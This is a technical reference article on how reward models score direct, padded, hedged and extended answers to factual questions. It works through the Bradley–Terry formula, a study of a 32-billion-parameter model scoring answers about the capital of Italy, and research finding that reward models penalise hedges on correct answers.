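# How reward models score direct, padded and extended answers to factual questions

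## What does a reward model's score mean?

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a number instead of text. It takes a prompt, such as a question, and a response to that prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the number as a measure of how "preferable" the response is. Developers use it to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to pick one response out of several.

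Small differences in score can affect how an assistant talks, including whether it answers a simple question with one word or a paragraph. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) scored five answers to a question about the capital of Italy, and the bare answer "Rome" received the highest score. Whether such a lead is large, and whether it reflects quality at all, depends on how a reward model produces its scores.

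### From a language model to one number

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. An output layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a much smaller one that multiplies the hidden state by a set of learned weights and sums the products. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to recognise culturally appropriate answers, gives the formula for the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token, w the weights and b a learned constant. The score has no upper or lower limit, so 4.5 and −9.5 are both ordinary values.

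A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The labels come from people or from another language model. For InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a reward model of 6 billion parameters that went through the data only once, because further passes quickly made it worse on new pairs. Reward models have since grown, but they are trained in much the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes one built from a language model of 72 billion parameters and trained on pairs that people labelled, and also reports that one pass worked best.

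### The Bradley–Terry formula

The link between labels and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the version for reward models by writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength then leaves

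P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. It gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), or 88%, for a gap of 2 points. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

During training, the reward model scores both responses in a pair. The loss, which is the quantity training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) derives that each pair's influence on the model's weights is proportional to 1 minus that probability.

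| Winner's score minus loser's score | Probability of the label | Loss | Pull on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A training pair changes the reward model a lot when the model scores the two answers in the wrong order, and very little when the preferred answer already scores well above the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the training data doesn't specify how high either score should be.

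### Why a negative score is not a bad score

If two responses score 3 and 1, adding 10 to both leaves the gap at 2, the probability at 88% and the loss at 0.13, so training doesn't favour one version over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. The answers to one question may all score around 5 and the answers to another around −5, without the first set being any better.

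According to NVIDIA's 2024 model card for its reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a higher score means a better response only among responses to the same prompt. In the card's example, the prompt is "What is 1+1?", and the response "1+1=2" scores −3.28 while "1+1=3" scores −4.28, so even a correct answer can have a negative score.

The gap in that example is 1, which the formula converts to 73%. This is the predicted chance that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring response, not the probability that 1+1 equals 2. The prediction is only rough here because NVIDIA trained the model with a mixture of the Bradley–Terry loss and a second method that predicts ratings directly.

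Score gaps are also hard to compare between reward models. Widening the gap on a correctly ordered pair always lowers the loss, so longer training tends to produce a wider scale. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports models whose training loss fell below 0.04, a level that a single pair reaches at a gap of about 3.2. The researchers divided every gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores before comparing models.

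The restriction to one prompt exists because most preference datasets only compare responses to the same prompt. The formula also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) studies labels of this kind, which would make scores comparable across questions.

### Only the last output counts

The scoring layer can produce a number at every token of a response, since every token has a hidden state. Ordinary training uses only the number at the end-of-response token, a marker that follows the last word. This number is the final score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes its score from this token, as do most models of this type.

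The outputs at earlier tokens correspond to partial responses, and together they form the response's token-level trajectory. In a standard reward model, these earlier outputs mean very little. Nikulkov trained seven such models and checked how often each gave the better response in a pair the higher number. They did so in 84% to 94% of pairs at the final token, but in only 48% to 60% halfway through the responses, where chance is 50%. He then changed the training to make the earlier outputs informative, and his curves for the answers about Rome can be interpreted only because of that change.

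An ordinary reward model outputs one number after processing the whole response. It makes no separate deduction for an opening phrase, so any effect of the opening must be part of that number.

### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy maximises its average score minus β times the drift, where the developers choose β. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't affect this procedure, because the policy gains the same amount whatever it writes.

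Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If "Paris" leads "It is Paris" by 0.1 points, the formula predicts that labellers would choose "Paris" only 52.5% of the time, but best-of-N selection between the two takes it every time. A related weakness of the training method, listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the Bradley–Terry model has no label for "equally good", so a labeller who sees no difference still has to pick a winner.

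### Scores with and without written criteria

The reward models described so far are scalar reward models, which give each response a single number. They are trained without an explicit definition of a good response, and the criteria they learn from the pairs are stored in their weights, where nobody can read them directly. Each score combines accuracy, tone and length. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* separates these somewhat by giving each response five numbers, for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness.

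*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes scalar models from two alternatives that put the judgement into words. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to act as a judge, or train a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Both can work from written criteria. A widely used judging prompt from 2023, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail among the factors to consider, and adds, "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." More recent systems use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) asks for criteria that have a clear pass or fail and do not give the answer. For a question about the capital of France, one such criterion could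 be "names the correct city".

"Paris" and "It is Paris" both meet that single criterion, so the judge has no stated reason to rank one above the other. A developer who wants short answers has to say so in the criteria. Even then, the judge may not follow them, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that many rubric systems add the results back into one number, which again makes scores hard to compare across prompts.

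### One question and its variants

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" as an example of a prompt and a response. A direct answer states only the requested fact, as "Paris" does here. Words before the fact are a prefix, and words after it are a suffix. (In reinforcement learning, "prefix" often means the first part of an unfinished response, but "partial response" is a less confusing name for that.) Filler is any addition that changes neither the answer nor how confidently the response states it.

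| Response | Addition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | none | (direct answer) |
| It is Paris | prefix | nothing: filler |
| I think it is Paris | prefix | lower stated confidence |
| I know it is Paris | prefix | higher stated confidence |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | suffix | a new claim, true |
| Paris, which lies on the Rhine | suffix | a new claim, false |

The additions all make the response longer, but they should be judged separately rather than lumped together as "padding". "It is" takes a moment to read and adds no information. "I think" expresses the speaker's uncertainty, which may be warranted. A language model that often gets capitals wrong has good reason to hedge, but a reward model that sees only the text has no information about how often that happens. The remark about the river can be right or wrong regardless of the answer, so a reward model that lowers the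 score for "Rhine" may be responding to a factual error. Other phrases are harder to classify. Some readers take the first word of "Certainly! It is Paris" as politeness, and others take it as a claim to be sure.

To find out which change moved a score, researchers use a minimal pair, two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the feature being tested. For example, "I think it is Paris" and "I know it is Paris" both have five words and differ only in stated confidence. The two river responses likewise differ only in whether they are true. Comparing "Paris" with "I think it is Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a much worse test, because confidence, content and length all change at once. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasting pairs to separate the effect of a response's style from the effect of its substance.

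Even small differences between replies can change the score. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every possible one-token reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". One model with 2 billion parameters scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "love" at 4.34. That gap of 0.22 corresponds to a 55% probability that "LOVE" is preferred to "love". The ten models also ranked the replies very differently, even those from the same developer, so a single minimal pair on a single model is weak evidence about reward models in general.

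### When is a preference for brevity a mistake?

A reward model may be right to score "Paris" above "It is Paris", because "Paris" supplies the one fact requested and the extra words only take time to read. If the prompt requires a one-word answer, a longer response breaks the instruction. But some people find a bare word curt, and a full sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" confirms that the assistant understood the question.

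Length bias is a difference in score caused by length when correctness and useful content are the same. It can favour long or short responses, although the literature is mostly about bias towards long ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) explains that people tend to prefer detailed responses, which have more words, so a reward model can learn to reward word count instead of detail. The bias may also come from the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels are judgements, not ground truth, and that a labeller may choose a longer response because it looks more helpful, or prefer a wrong response because it sounds confident.

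Checking a reward model's scores requires comparing them with people's choices. A gap of 2 in favour of "Paris" means the model predicts that 88% of labellers would choose it. If a fresh group of readers splits evenly, the model has overstated the preference. If 88% of them choose "Paris", the model has predicted them well, and any remaining objection is to the readers' taste.

The other useful check is to change the question so that the extra words are needed. Someone who asks "What is the capital of France, and on which river does it lie?" would want the answer to mention the Seine. If a reward model still scored "Paris" alone highest, it would be rewarding brevity over completeness.

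## What happened when one reward model scored five answers to a question about the capital of Italy?

In an April 2026 paper, Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, describes how a reward model with 32 billion parameters scored five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?" For each answer, he plotted the model's output after every token. Three of the answers are correct, and he made the other two by adding a wrong suffix to "Rome".

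| Response | Label in the paper | What happened to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | correct | highest final score of the five |
| It is Rome | correct, extra prefix | fell at first, then rose sharply when "Rome" appeared |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | correct, extra suffix | fell after "Rome", then partly recovered |
| Rome, GA | wrong suffix | fell after "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | wrong suffix | fell after "Rome" |

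Nikulkov's discussion identifies the highest-scoring answer but doesn't rank the other four or give the differences between any of the scores, so "It is Rome" could have scored just below "Rome" or far below it.

He concludes that the model prefers direct answers without filler. The final scores do put "Rome" above "It is Rome", but he bases his conclusion on the drop in the model's output at the start of "It is Rome". That drop could have another explanation, depending on what the outputs before the last one mean.

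### Training the earlier outputs

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on final scores, so an ordinary reward model can output anything at earlier tokens without increasing its loss. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives the extreme example of a model that outputs 0 at every token except the last, where it outputs the proper score. For "It is Rome", that model's scores would stay at 0 until the last token and provide no information about the words "It is".

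Nikulkov calls his remedy temporally coherent reward modelling. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and adds two terms:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + 0.01 × lookahead term + 0.1 × smoothness term

The lookahead term is the sum of the squared differences between each earlier output and the final score. The smoothness term is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a response has outputs of 3, 5 and 6, where 6 is the final score. The lookahead term is (3 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² = 10, which adds 0.10 to the loss. The smoothness term is (3 − 5)² + (5 − 6)² = 5, which adds 0.50. Both terms apply to both the preferred and the rejected response.

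A model could reduce these terms by moving its final scores towards its less accurate early ones, which would spoil the only output that developers normally use. To prevent this, Nikulkov uses a stop-gradient, which treats the later number in each difference as fixed so that training changes only the earlier one. He writes that the final scores lose accuracy faster without the stop-gradient, but his tables for the lookahead term show the reverse. At a lookahead weight of 1.0, final-token accuracy is 72.8% with it and 83.8% without it. At 0.01, the weight he chose for his main models, the accuracies are almost identical (92.7% and 92.6%), so the discrepancy hardly affects the demonstration about Rome.

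### Why the result is an average

Both terms use squared differences, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean. In an invented example, 70% of the possible continuations after the word "Rome" end with a final score of 6 and 30% end with a 4. The model has to output one number before the rest of the response arrives, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is 5.4.

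| Output after "Rome" | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.00 |
| 5.4 | 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84 |

The best output is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4, although no finished response in the example scores 5.4. More generally, the average squared error of a guess g equals the variance of the final score plus (mean − g)². The model can't change the variance, so the error is smallest when g equals the mean. Nikulkov's first lemma shows that the lookahead term is smallest when each output equals the conditional expectation of the final score, which is its average over all the ways the response could continue from that point.

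The smoothness term leads to the same average in more steps. Suppose that the 30% of continuations all begin with a comma, and that half of them get a final score of 5 and half get 3. The best output after the comma is then 4. The output after "Rome" should match the average of the outputs that come next, which is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4. Averaging the final scores of the three responses directly also gives 0.7 × 6 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 = 5.4. Nikulkov's second lemma proves this for responses of any bounded length by starting at the final score and working backwards one token at a time.

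A sequence with this property is a martingale, meaning that its next value equals its present one on average. UiPath's *Learning to classify sequences one token at a time*, which describes a related method for classifying text, puts the idea informally: "Your belief today should match what you expect to believe tomorrow." So if one token lowers the value, other tokens that could have come instead would have raised it. Without the stop-gradient, training could move both numbers in each difference. Every output would then settle halfway between the previous output and the average next one, and the curve would lag behind new information.

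In reinforcement learning, a function that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished attempt is called a value function, hence the title of Nikulkov's paper. The lookahead term has the same form as Monte Carlo training of a value function, which compares each prediction with the final result. The smoothness term corresponds to temporal-difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one.

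### How well the training worked

Nikulkov trained his models on nine tenths of a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. Accuracy is again the share of pairs in which the better response received the higher score. These are the results for the two 32-billion-parameter models, both built from Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Temporally coherent model |
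|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the final token | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy at the middle token | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Mean squared difference between earlier outputs and the final score | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| Mean squared difference between neighbouring outputs | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The extra terms made the first half of a response far more informative and barely changed final accuracy. The curves also became much smoother. After taking square roots, the typical change from one token to the next fell from about 1 point to about 0.1, and the typical distance from the final score fell from 1.4 points to 0.6.

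Smaller models gained less. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, middle-token accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%, not far above chance. The demonstration about Rome used the largest model in the study, which also had the best middle-token accuracy. Repeating it with a small model might produce curves that mean very little.

### The fall after "It"

To extend the invented example to "It is Rome", suppose that 80% of continuations after "It" become "It is Rome", which scores 5.8. The other 20% name the wrong city or go off topic, and score −1.

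| Text so far | Possible final scores | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 6 (70%), 4 (30%) | 5.40 |
| Rome, then end of response | 6 | 6.00 |
| It | 5.8 (80%), −1 (20%) | 4.44 |
| It is Rome, then end of response | 5.8 | 5.80 |

The output after "It" is 0.96 below the output after "Rome", because "It" leaves open the possibility of a wrong answer. That possibility disappears when "Rome" completes "It is Rome", and the output jumps, so the finished answers differ by only 0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance that a labeller would choose "Rome" over "It is Rome". Mistaking the earlier gap for the penalty on "It is Rome" would give 72%.

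The output after "It" can be lower than the output after "Rome" even if "It is Rome" gets no penalty. If "It is Rome" also ended at 6, the output after "It" would be 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6, still well below the 5.4 after "Rome". The early difference can also be the reverse of the final one. Suppose the text comes from a language model that almost never gets capitals wrong, so that 99% of continuations after "It" become "It is Rome" at 5.8. With the other numbers unchanged, the output after "It" would be 5.73, higher than the 5.4 after "Rome", even though the finished "It is Rome" still scores 0.2 less than the finished "Rome".

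So a fall in the trajectory means the forecast changed, and only the difference between two final scores measures a penalty on a finished answer. Nikulkov similarly cautions earlier in his paper that an intermediate output reflects the expected outcome after continuation, not the quality of the words so far. His reading of the curve for "It is Rome" doesn't follow that caution. The curve rises sharply at "Rome", but any good forecast would do that when the correct city appears, whether or not the model lowers its final score for the opening words.

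Nikulkov's description also doesn't specify what level the output falls from. "It" is the first token of the response, so there is no earlier output to compare it with. The fall could mean a drop from "It" to "is", or a start below the level of the curve for "Rome". For his calculations, Nikulkov assigns an empty response a score of 0, so the final score is the sum of the changes at "It", "is" and "Rome". Under either reading, a large negative change followed by a larger positive one can leave the finished answer with almost no penalty.

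Other definitions of a partial score would produce different curves from the same final scores. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a partial response by the score of its best possible completion instead of the average score of its completions. In the invented example, the output would be 6 after "Rome" and 5.8 after "It". The early difference would be 0.2, the same as the penalty on the finished answer, because the chance of a wrong city would no longer matter. Rashid and colleagues use a third definition. They train the reward model on pairs of partial responses, assuming that the beginning of the winning response beats the beginning of the losing one. The gap between two outputs gives the probability that a full response with the first beginning beats a full response with the second.

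### Two suffixes with the same beginning

The answers "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" and "Rome, also known as The City of Love" are identical through "The". Since no output depends on later tokens, their trajectories must also be identical up to that point. The earliest they can separate is at the next word, which is "Eternal" in the first answer and "City" in the second.

Any part of the fall after "Rome" that occurs before "Eternal" is the same for the true and the false suffix, so it can't be a reaction to a false statement. The comma may lower the forecast because it rules out the bare answer, which has the highest final score, or because a longer response has more room for mistakes. Both reasons applied in the invented example, where the output dropped from 5.4 to 4 at the comma because the response could no longer end at 6 and still had an even chance of ending at 3. A true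 suffix would then raise the output to 5, and a false one would lower it to 3.

Nikulkov attributes the partial recovery in the curve for "The Eternal City" to the model having confirmed that the suffix contains no factual errors. That fits the curve, but the phrase's familiarity could also explain the recovery. "The Eternal City" is a stock nickname for Rome and often appears next to the city's name, while "The City of Love" usually appears next to the names of other cities. In their study of one-word replies, Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, so a phrase may score higher just because it is common. Testing a suffix that is true but unusual, such as a correct remark about a minor Roman street, would help to separate the two explanations.

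The score recovered only partially, and "Rome" alone finished higher than the answer with a true and relevant addition. The scores don't show why, because the addition both lengthens the response and answers a question that nobody asked.

### Is "Rome, GA" still a correct answer?

Nikulkov lists "Rome, GA" as a correct answer with a wrong suffix. In an American address, though, "GA" stands for Georgia, and "Rome, GA" is a city of about 38,000 people in the north-west of that state. Read this way, the response names a different city from the capital of Italy and is as wrong as "Milan".

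A generous labeller might treat "GA" as a slip after a correct answer. The model's score after "Rome" doesn't show which reading is right, because the text up to that point is the same as in the direct answer. The fall at the end of "Rome, GA" suggests that the score for "Rome" doesn't simply stay in place once the right word has appeared. The fall doesn't measure how much a false addition lowers the score of an answer that remains correct, because "Rome, GA" would ordinarily be read as the city in Georgia, which makes the whole answer wrong.

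The answer that adds "The City of Love" still names the right city, but the nickname is hard to check because no official register of nicknames exists. People usually use it for Paris, and also for Venice, Verona and other places. It isn't a standard name for Rome, so most readers would probably call the suffix a mistake. The name does have some basis, since "Roma" spelled backwards is "amor", the Latin word for love, and the emperor Hadrian built a temple in Rome to Venus and Roma together. The claim that Rome is "also known as" the City of Love is hard to refute outright, because one group of people using the name would make it true.

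The pair is still the best-controlled comparison among the five answers, because both suffixes consist of "also known as" and a nickname, and their lengths differ by only one word. A difference in final scores would be easier to interpret if anyone could check the added claim, as with "Rome, which lies on the Tiber" and "Rome, which lies on the Danube". Larger tests of false additions appear later in this reference.

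### An eleventh Fibonacci number

Nikulkov also used the prompt "Give me the first 10 numbers of the Fibonacci sequence". In this sequence each number is the sum of the two before it, and the correct response is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. He compared this response with one that has 10 in place of 8 and one that adds an eleventh number.

In the response with the wrong number, the temporally coherent model's output fell sharply at the error and then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. The ordinary reward model's output was too noisy to show a similar drop or recovery. In the overlong response, the temporally coherent model's output fell when the list went past ten.

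The prompt for the number sequence asks for ten numbers, so an eleventh breaks the instruction even if it correctly continues the sequence. A reward model with no preference for short answers should therefore still lower its score for the eleventh number, and should raise it again if the prompt asked for eleven. The extra words in "It is Rome" are also unrequested, but they break no instruction because the question about Italy sets no limit.

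The fall also isn't good evidence that the model reliably checks such limits. On RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 38.1 out of 100 on following precise instructions, the same as its ordinary counterpart. Nikulkov discusses the fall in the curve but doesn't give the final gap between the ten-number and eleven-number responses.

### Errors in the forecasts

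The lemmas describe what perfect training would produce. Nikulkov tested how close his models came and found that their outputs were only approximate averages.

Early in a response, the outputs were too low for responses that labellers preferred and too high for those they rejected. Even a perfect forecast would show this pattern, because the first few tokens aren't enough to tell which response will turn out better. A more informative test used the forecast's remaining error, which is the final score minus the current output. If the output were a true conditional expectation, this error would be uncorrelated with it. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high outputs tended to be followed by further rises and low ones by further falls. The outputs were too cautious, which he takes as a sign that the model doesn't make full use of the text it has already processed.

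The score often jumps at the end-of-response token. Nikulkov attributes this to the fact that, until this token appears, more text could still follow and add something right or wrong. In the invented example, the output was 5.4 after "Rome" and the final score was 6, a rise of 0.6 with no new word. The last word of an answer is therefore the wrong place to compare two curves, especially for direct answers. If "Rome" is a single token, its curve consists of only two points and the jump between them.

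The averages also depend on the continuations in the training data. Training responses were up to 1,024 tokens long, and the lookahead and smoothness terms are sums over tokens, so a 500-token response contributes hundreds of times as many differences as a one-word answer. In ordinary chat data, a response that begins with "Rome" probably continues for at least a sentence. The model's output after "Rome" may therefore be mostly a forecast for responses that continue, with little weight on the chance that the response stops there.

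Forecasts were less accurate on unfamiliar data. Given only the first half of each response, one temporally coherent model picked the better response in 84.6% of pairs from the dataset it was trained on. That fell to 71.1% and 58.0% on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless. Its accuracy at the final token also fell, from 92.1% to 75.4% on UltraFeedback and 62.6% on Helpful-Harmless. One-word answers to geography questions may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

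In one of Nikulkov's worked examples, a mathematical solution moves from 2y = 2 to y = 2, and the reward model's output drops at the tokens that contain the mistake. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, gives some idea of how often such drops mark actual errors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on his general preference data scored 23.7 out of 100. A version trained on mathematics scored 44.9, and a specialised 72-billion-parameter model trained with a label for every step scored 78.3. A model trained on general preferences can therefore produce a clear curve for a chosen example and still miss many errors. Nikulkov doesn't report a ProcessBench score for the 32-billion-parameter model that scored the answers about Rome.

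### One question and one model

The final scores don't depend on any of these forecasts, so the problems with the curves don't affect the finding that "Rome" came first. The finding is still very small, because only three of the five answers are plainly correct, and a model that ordered those three at random would put the shortest first one time in three.

Nikulkov used only one wording of the question and of each addition. Christian and colleagues found that a prompt's framing can change reward models' scores considerably, so "Name the capital of Italy" might produce a different order. Prefixes other than "It is" might also score differently. "The capital of Italy is Rome" is longer but restates the question, and "I think it is Rome" adds a hedge, which the next section covers. None of the five answers ends with a full stop, which could also affect the scores because a full sentence without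 one may look unfinished.

The preference could come from the model, which was unusual. Its accuracy at the final token was almost the same as the ordinary model's after training on the same data, but two models can rank nearly all test pairs the same way and still order "Rome" and "It is Rome" differently. The ten models that Christian and colleagues compared also differed in how they ranked one-word replies. The preference could also come from the training pairs, which a later section examines.

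Nikulkov had already trained the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, but he doesn't report its scores for the five answers. Comparing the two models would require only five final scores from each, not readable trajectories. Repeating the comparison with a few hundred other questions would show whether "Rome" is a typical case.

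## Do words placed before a correct answer lower its score?

Nikulkov placed only the words "It is" before "Rome", and he doesn't report how much they changed the final score. Other researchers have tested different opening words on many more questions. Expressions of doubt usually lower the score, even when the answer is right, but thanks, concessions and personal statements have raised it in some reward models. Almost all of these openings also change what the response means, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of "It is".

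### Hedged answers to test questions

The largest of these tests concerns hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They took their questions from four collections in which the right answer is known:

- PlausibleQA, factual questions with believable wrong answers (738 test questions)
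- BigBench, a mixture of reasoning tasks (5,567)
- GSM8K-MC, school mathematics problems in multiple-choice form (7,468)
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects (13,542)

Five reward models scored the answers. Three belong to the Skywork series, and one of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

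The paper sets out how a reward model that can do the task should rank four versions of an answer. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, the ranking is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

The ranking puts a direct correct answer first and a direct wrong answer last. A reward model that follows it can score "Rome" above "I think it is Rome", but it can't score a hedged correct answer below a wrong one. It must also score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong one.

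A fixed deduction for hedging can't produce this ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer scores 2, a wrong one scores 1, and a hedge subtracts 1.5 from either. The hedged correct answer then scores 0.5, below the direct wrong answer's 1. The hedged wrong answer scores −0.5 and comes last, where the direct wrong answer should be. To fit the ranking, a hedge can lower the score of a correct answer but not of a wrong one.

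The ranking can reward honest hedging on average even if it marks down hedges on right answers, which may seem unfair when the speaker had good reason for doubt. If a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by b points and raises the score of a wrong one by a points, a speaker who is right with probability p gains from hedging on average when (1 − p) × a is greater than p × b. When a and b are equal, the speaker gains from hedging whenever they are more likely to be wrong than right. If a hedge lowers the score of wrong answers too, the speaker never gains from hedging.

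### What the five reward models did

This table averages the four collections with equal weight. The paper reports the penalty directly, and the first column is the second column plus the penalty.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Penalty (percentage points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |
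| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, the reward model scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B had the second-largest drop, although it was the leaderboard's best model. DeBERTa had the smallest drop, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even without hedging.

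The penalty counts how often the hedge moved the correct answer below the wrong one. In the invented example, the hedge lowered the correct answer's score by 1.5 points, which reversed the order because that answer led by only 1. If it had led by 2, the order would have stayed the same. The average penalty of 22.6 percentage points therefore leaves out any drop in score that was too small to reverse the order. When both versions were correct and the model had already ranked the right answer above the wrong one, the four newer models scored the direct version higher in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the collection.

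The last column compares two wrong answers that differ only in the hedge. The hedge is useful here because it warns the reader about a mistake, yet every model scored the unhedged answer higher on average. This tendency was strongest on the mathematics problems, where Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time.

The exception among the 20 combinations is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time. On questions where the model ranked the answers correctly, it scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one in 84.6% of cases, compared with only 23.5% where it ranked them incorrectly. This resembles a sensible treatment of uncertainty, in which a hedge raises the score of an answer that the model otherwise rates poorly.

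There are weaker signs of this elsewhere. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the preference for the direct correct answer was lower on questions the reward model got wrong, and in the remaining one it was 100.0% either way. The drop was often tiny, such as from 99.7% to 98.6% for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU. These reward models seem to have some information about which answers are doubtful, but in most cases it barely reduces the preference for directness.

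PlausibleQA is the collection most like the question about the capital of Italy. On it, the three models with 8 billion parameters chose the hedged correct answer over the direct wrong one in 63% to 78% of cases, compared with 27% to 47% on the mathematics problems. The mathematics results may therefore overstate the effect of hedges on simple factual questions.

Fein and colleagues also tested confidence labels placed after an answer (see the next section) and found a way to remove most of the hedging penalty (described in a later section).

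### Why a hedge is not filler

Adding "I'm not entirely sure" changes what a response claims, and readers act on that change. In an experiment reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 participants saw the beginning of an AI agent's response to questions about obscure capital cities and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. In a second experiment, where only wrong answers were hedged, participants learned within about 20 rounds to ignore almost every hedged answer.

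Filler such as "It is" expresses no doubt about the answer, so a reward model could penalise expressions of doubt without penalising filler, or the reverse.

The direct answers in the hedging test also aren't bare answers like "Rome", because both the direct and hedged versions contain the prefix "The answer is". Any penalty for those words applies equally to both and cancels out, so Fein and colleagues' test would give the same results whether a reward model deducted 2 points for them or nothing.

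The hedge adds seven words, so part of the penalty might come from the added length rather than the doubt. Comparing four responses would separate the two effects.

| Response | Words added before "the answer is" | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is Rome. | 0 | unchanged |
| To answer the question that you asked, the answer is Rome. | 7 | unchanged |
| I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Rome. | 7 | lower |
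| I'm very sure, and I know that the answer is Rome. | 7 | higher |

The difference in score between the first two responses would show how much seven uninformative words lower the score. The second and third responses are the same length, so the difference between their scores would show how much expressing doubt lowers the score. The last response would show whether the reward model gives higher scores for confidence in general or only lower scores for doubt.

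### Confident openings can also score lower

Zhou and colleagues ran a partial version of this comparison on capital cities. They used a DeBERTa reward model, the same one Fein and colleagues later used, to score openings of answers to the question "What is the capital of X?" The test covered 183 question–answer pairs and 30 common openings. The table shows the average scores alongside the choices of the 25 participants.

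| Type of opening | Example | Average score | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | It's | 4.03 | nearly 90% |
| Confident | I'm 100% certain it's | 0.82 | nearly 90% |
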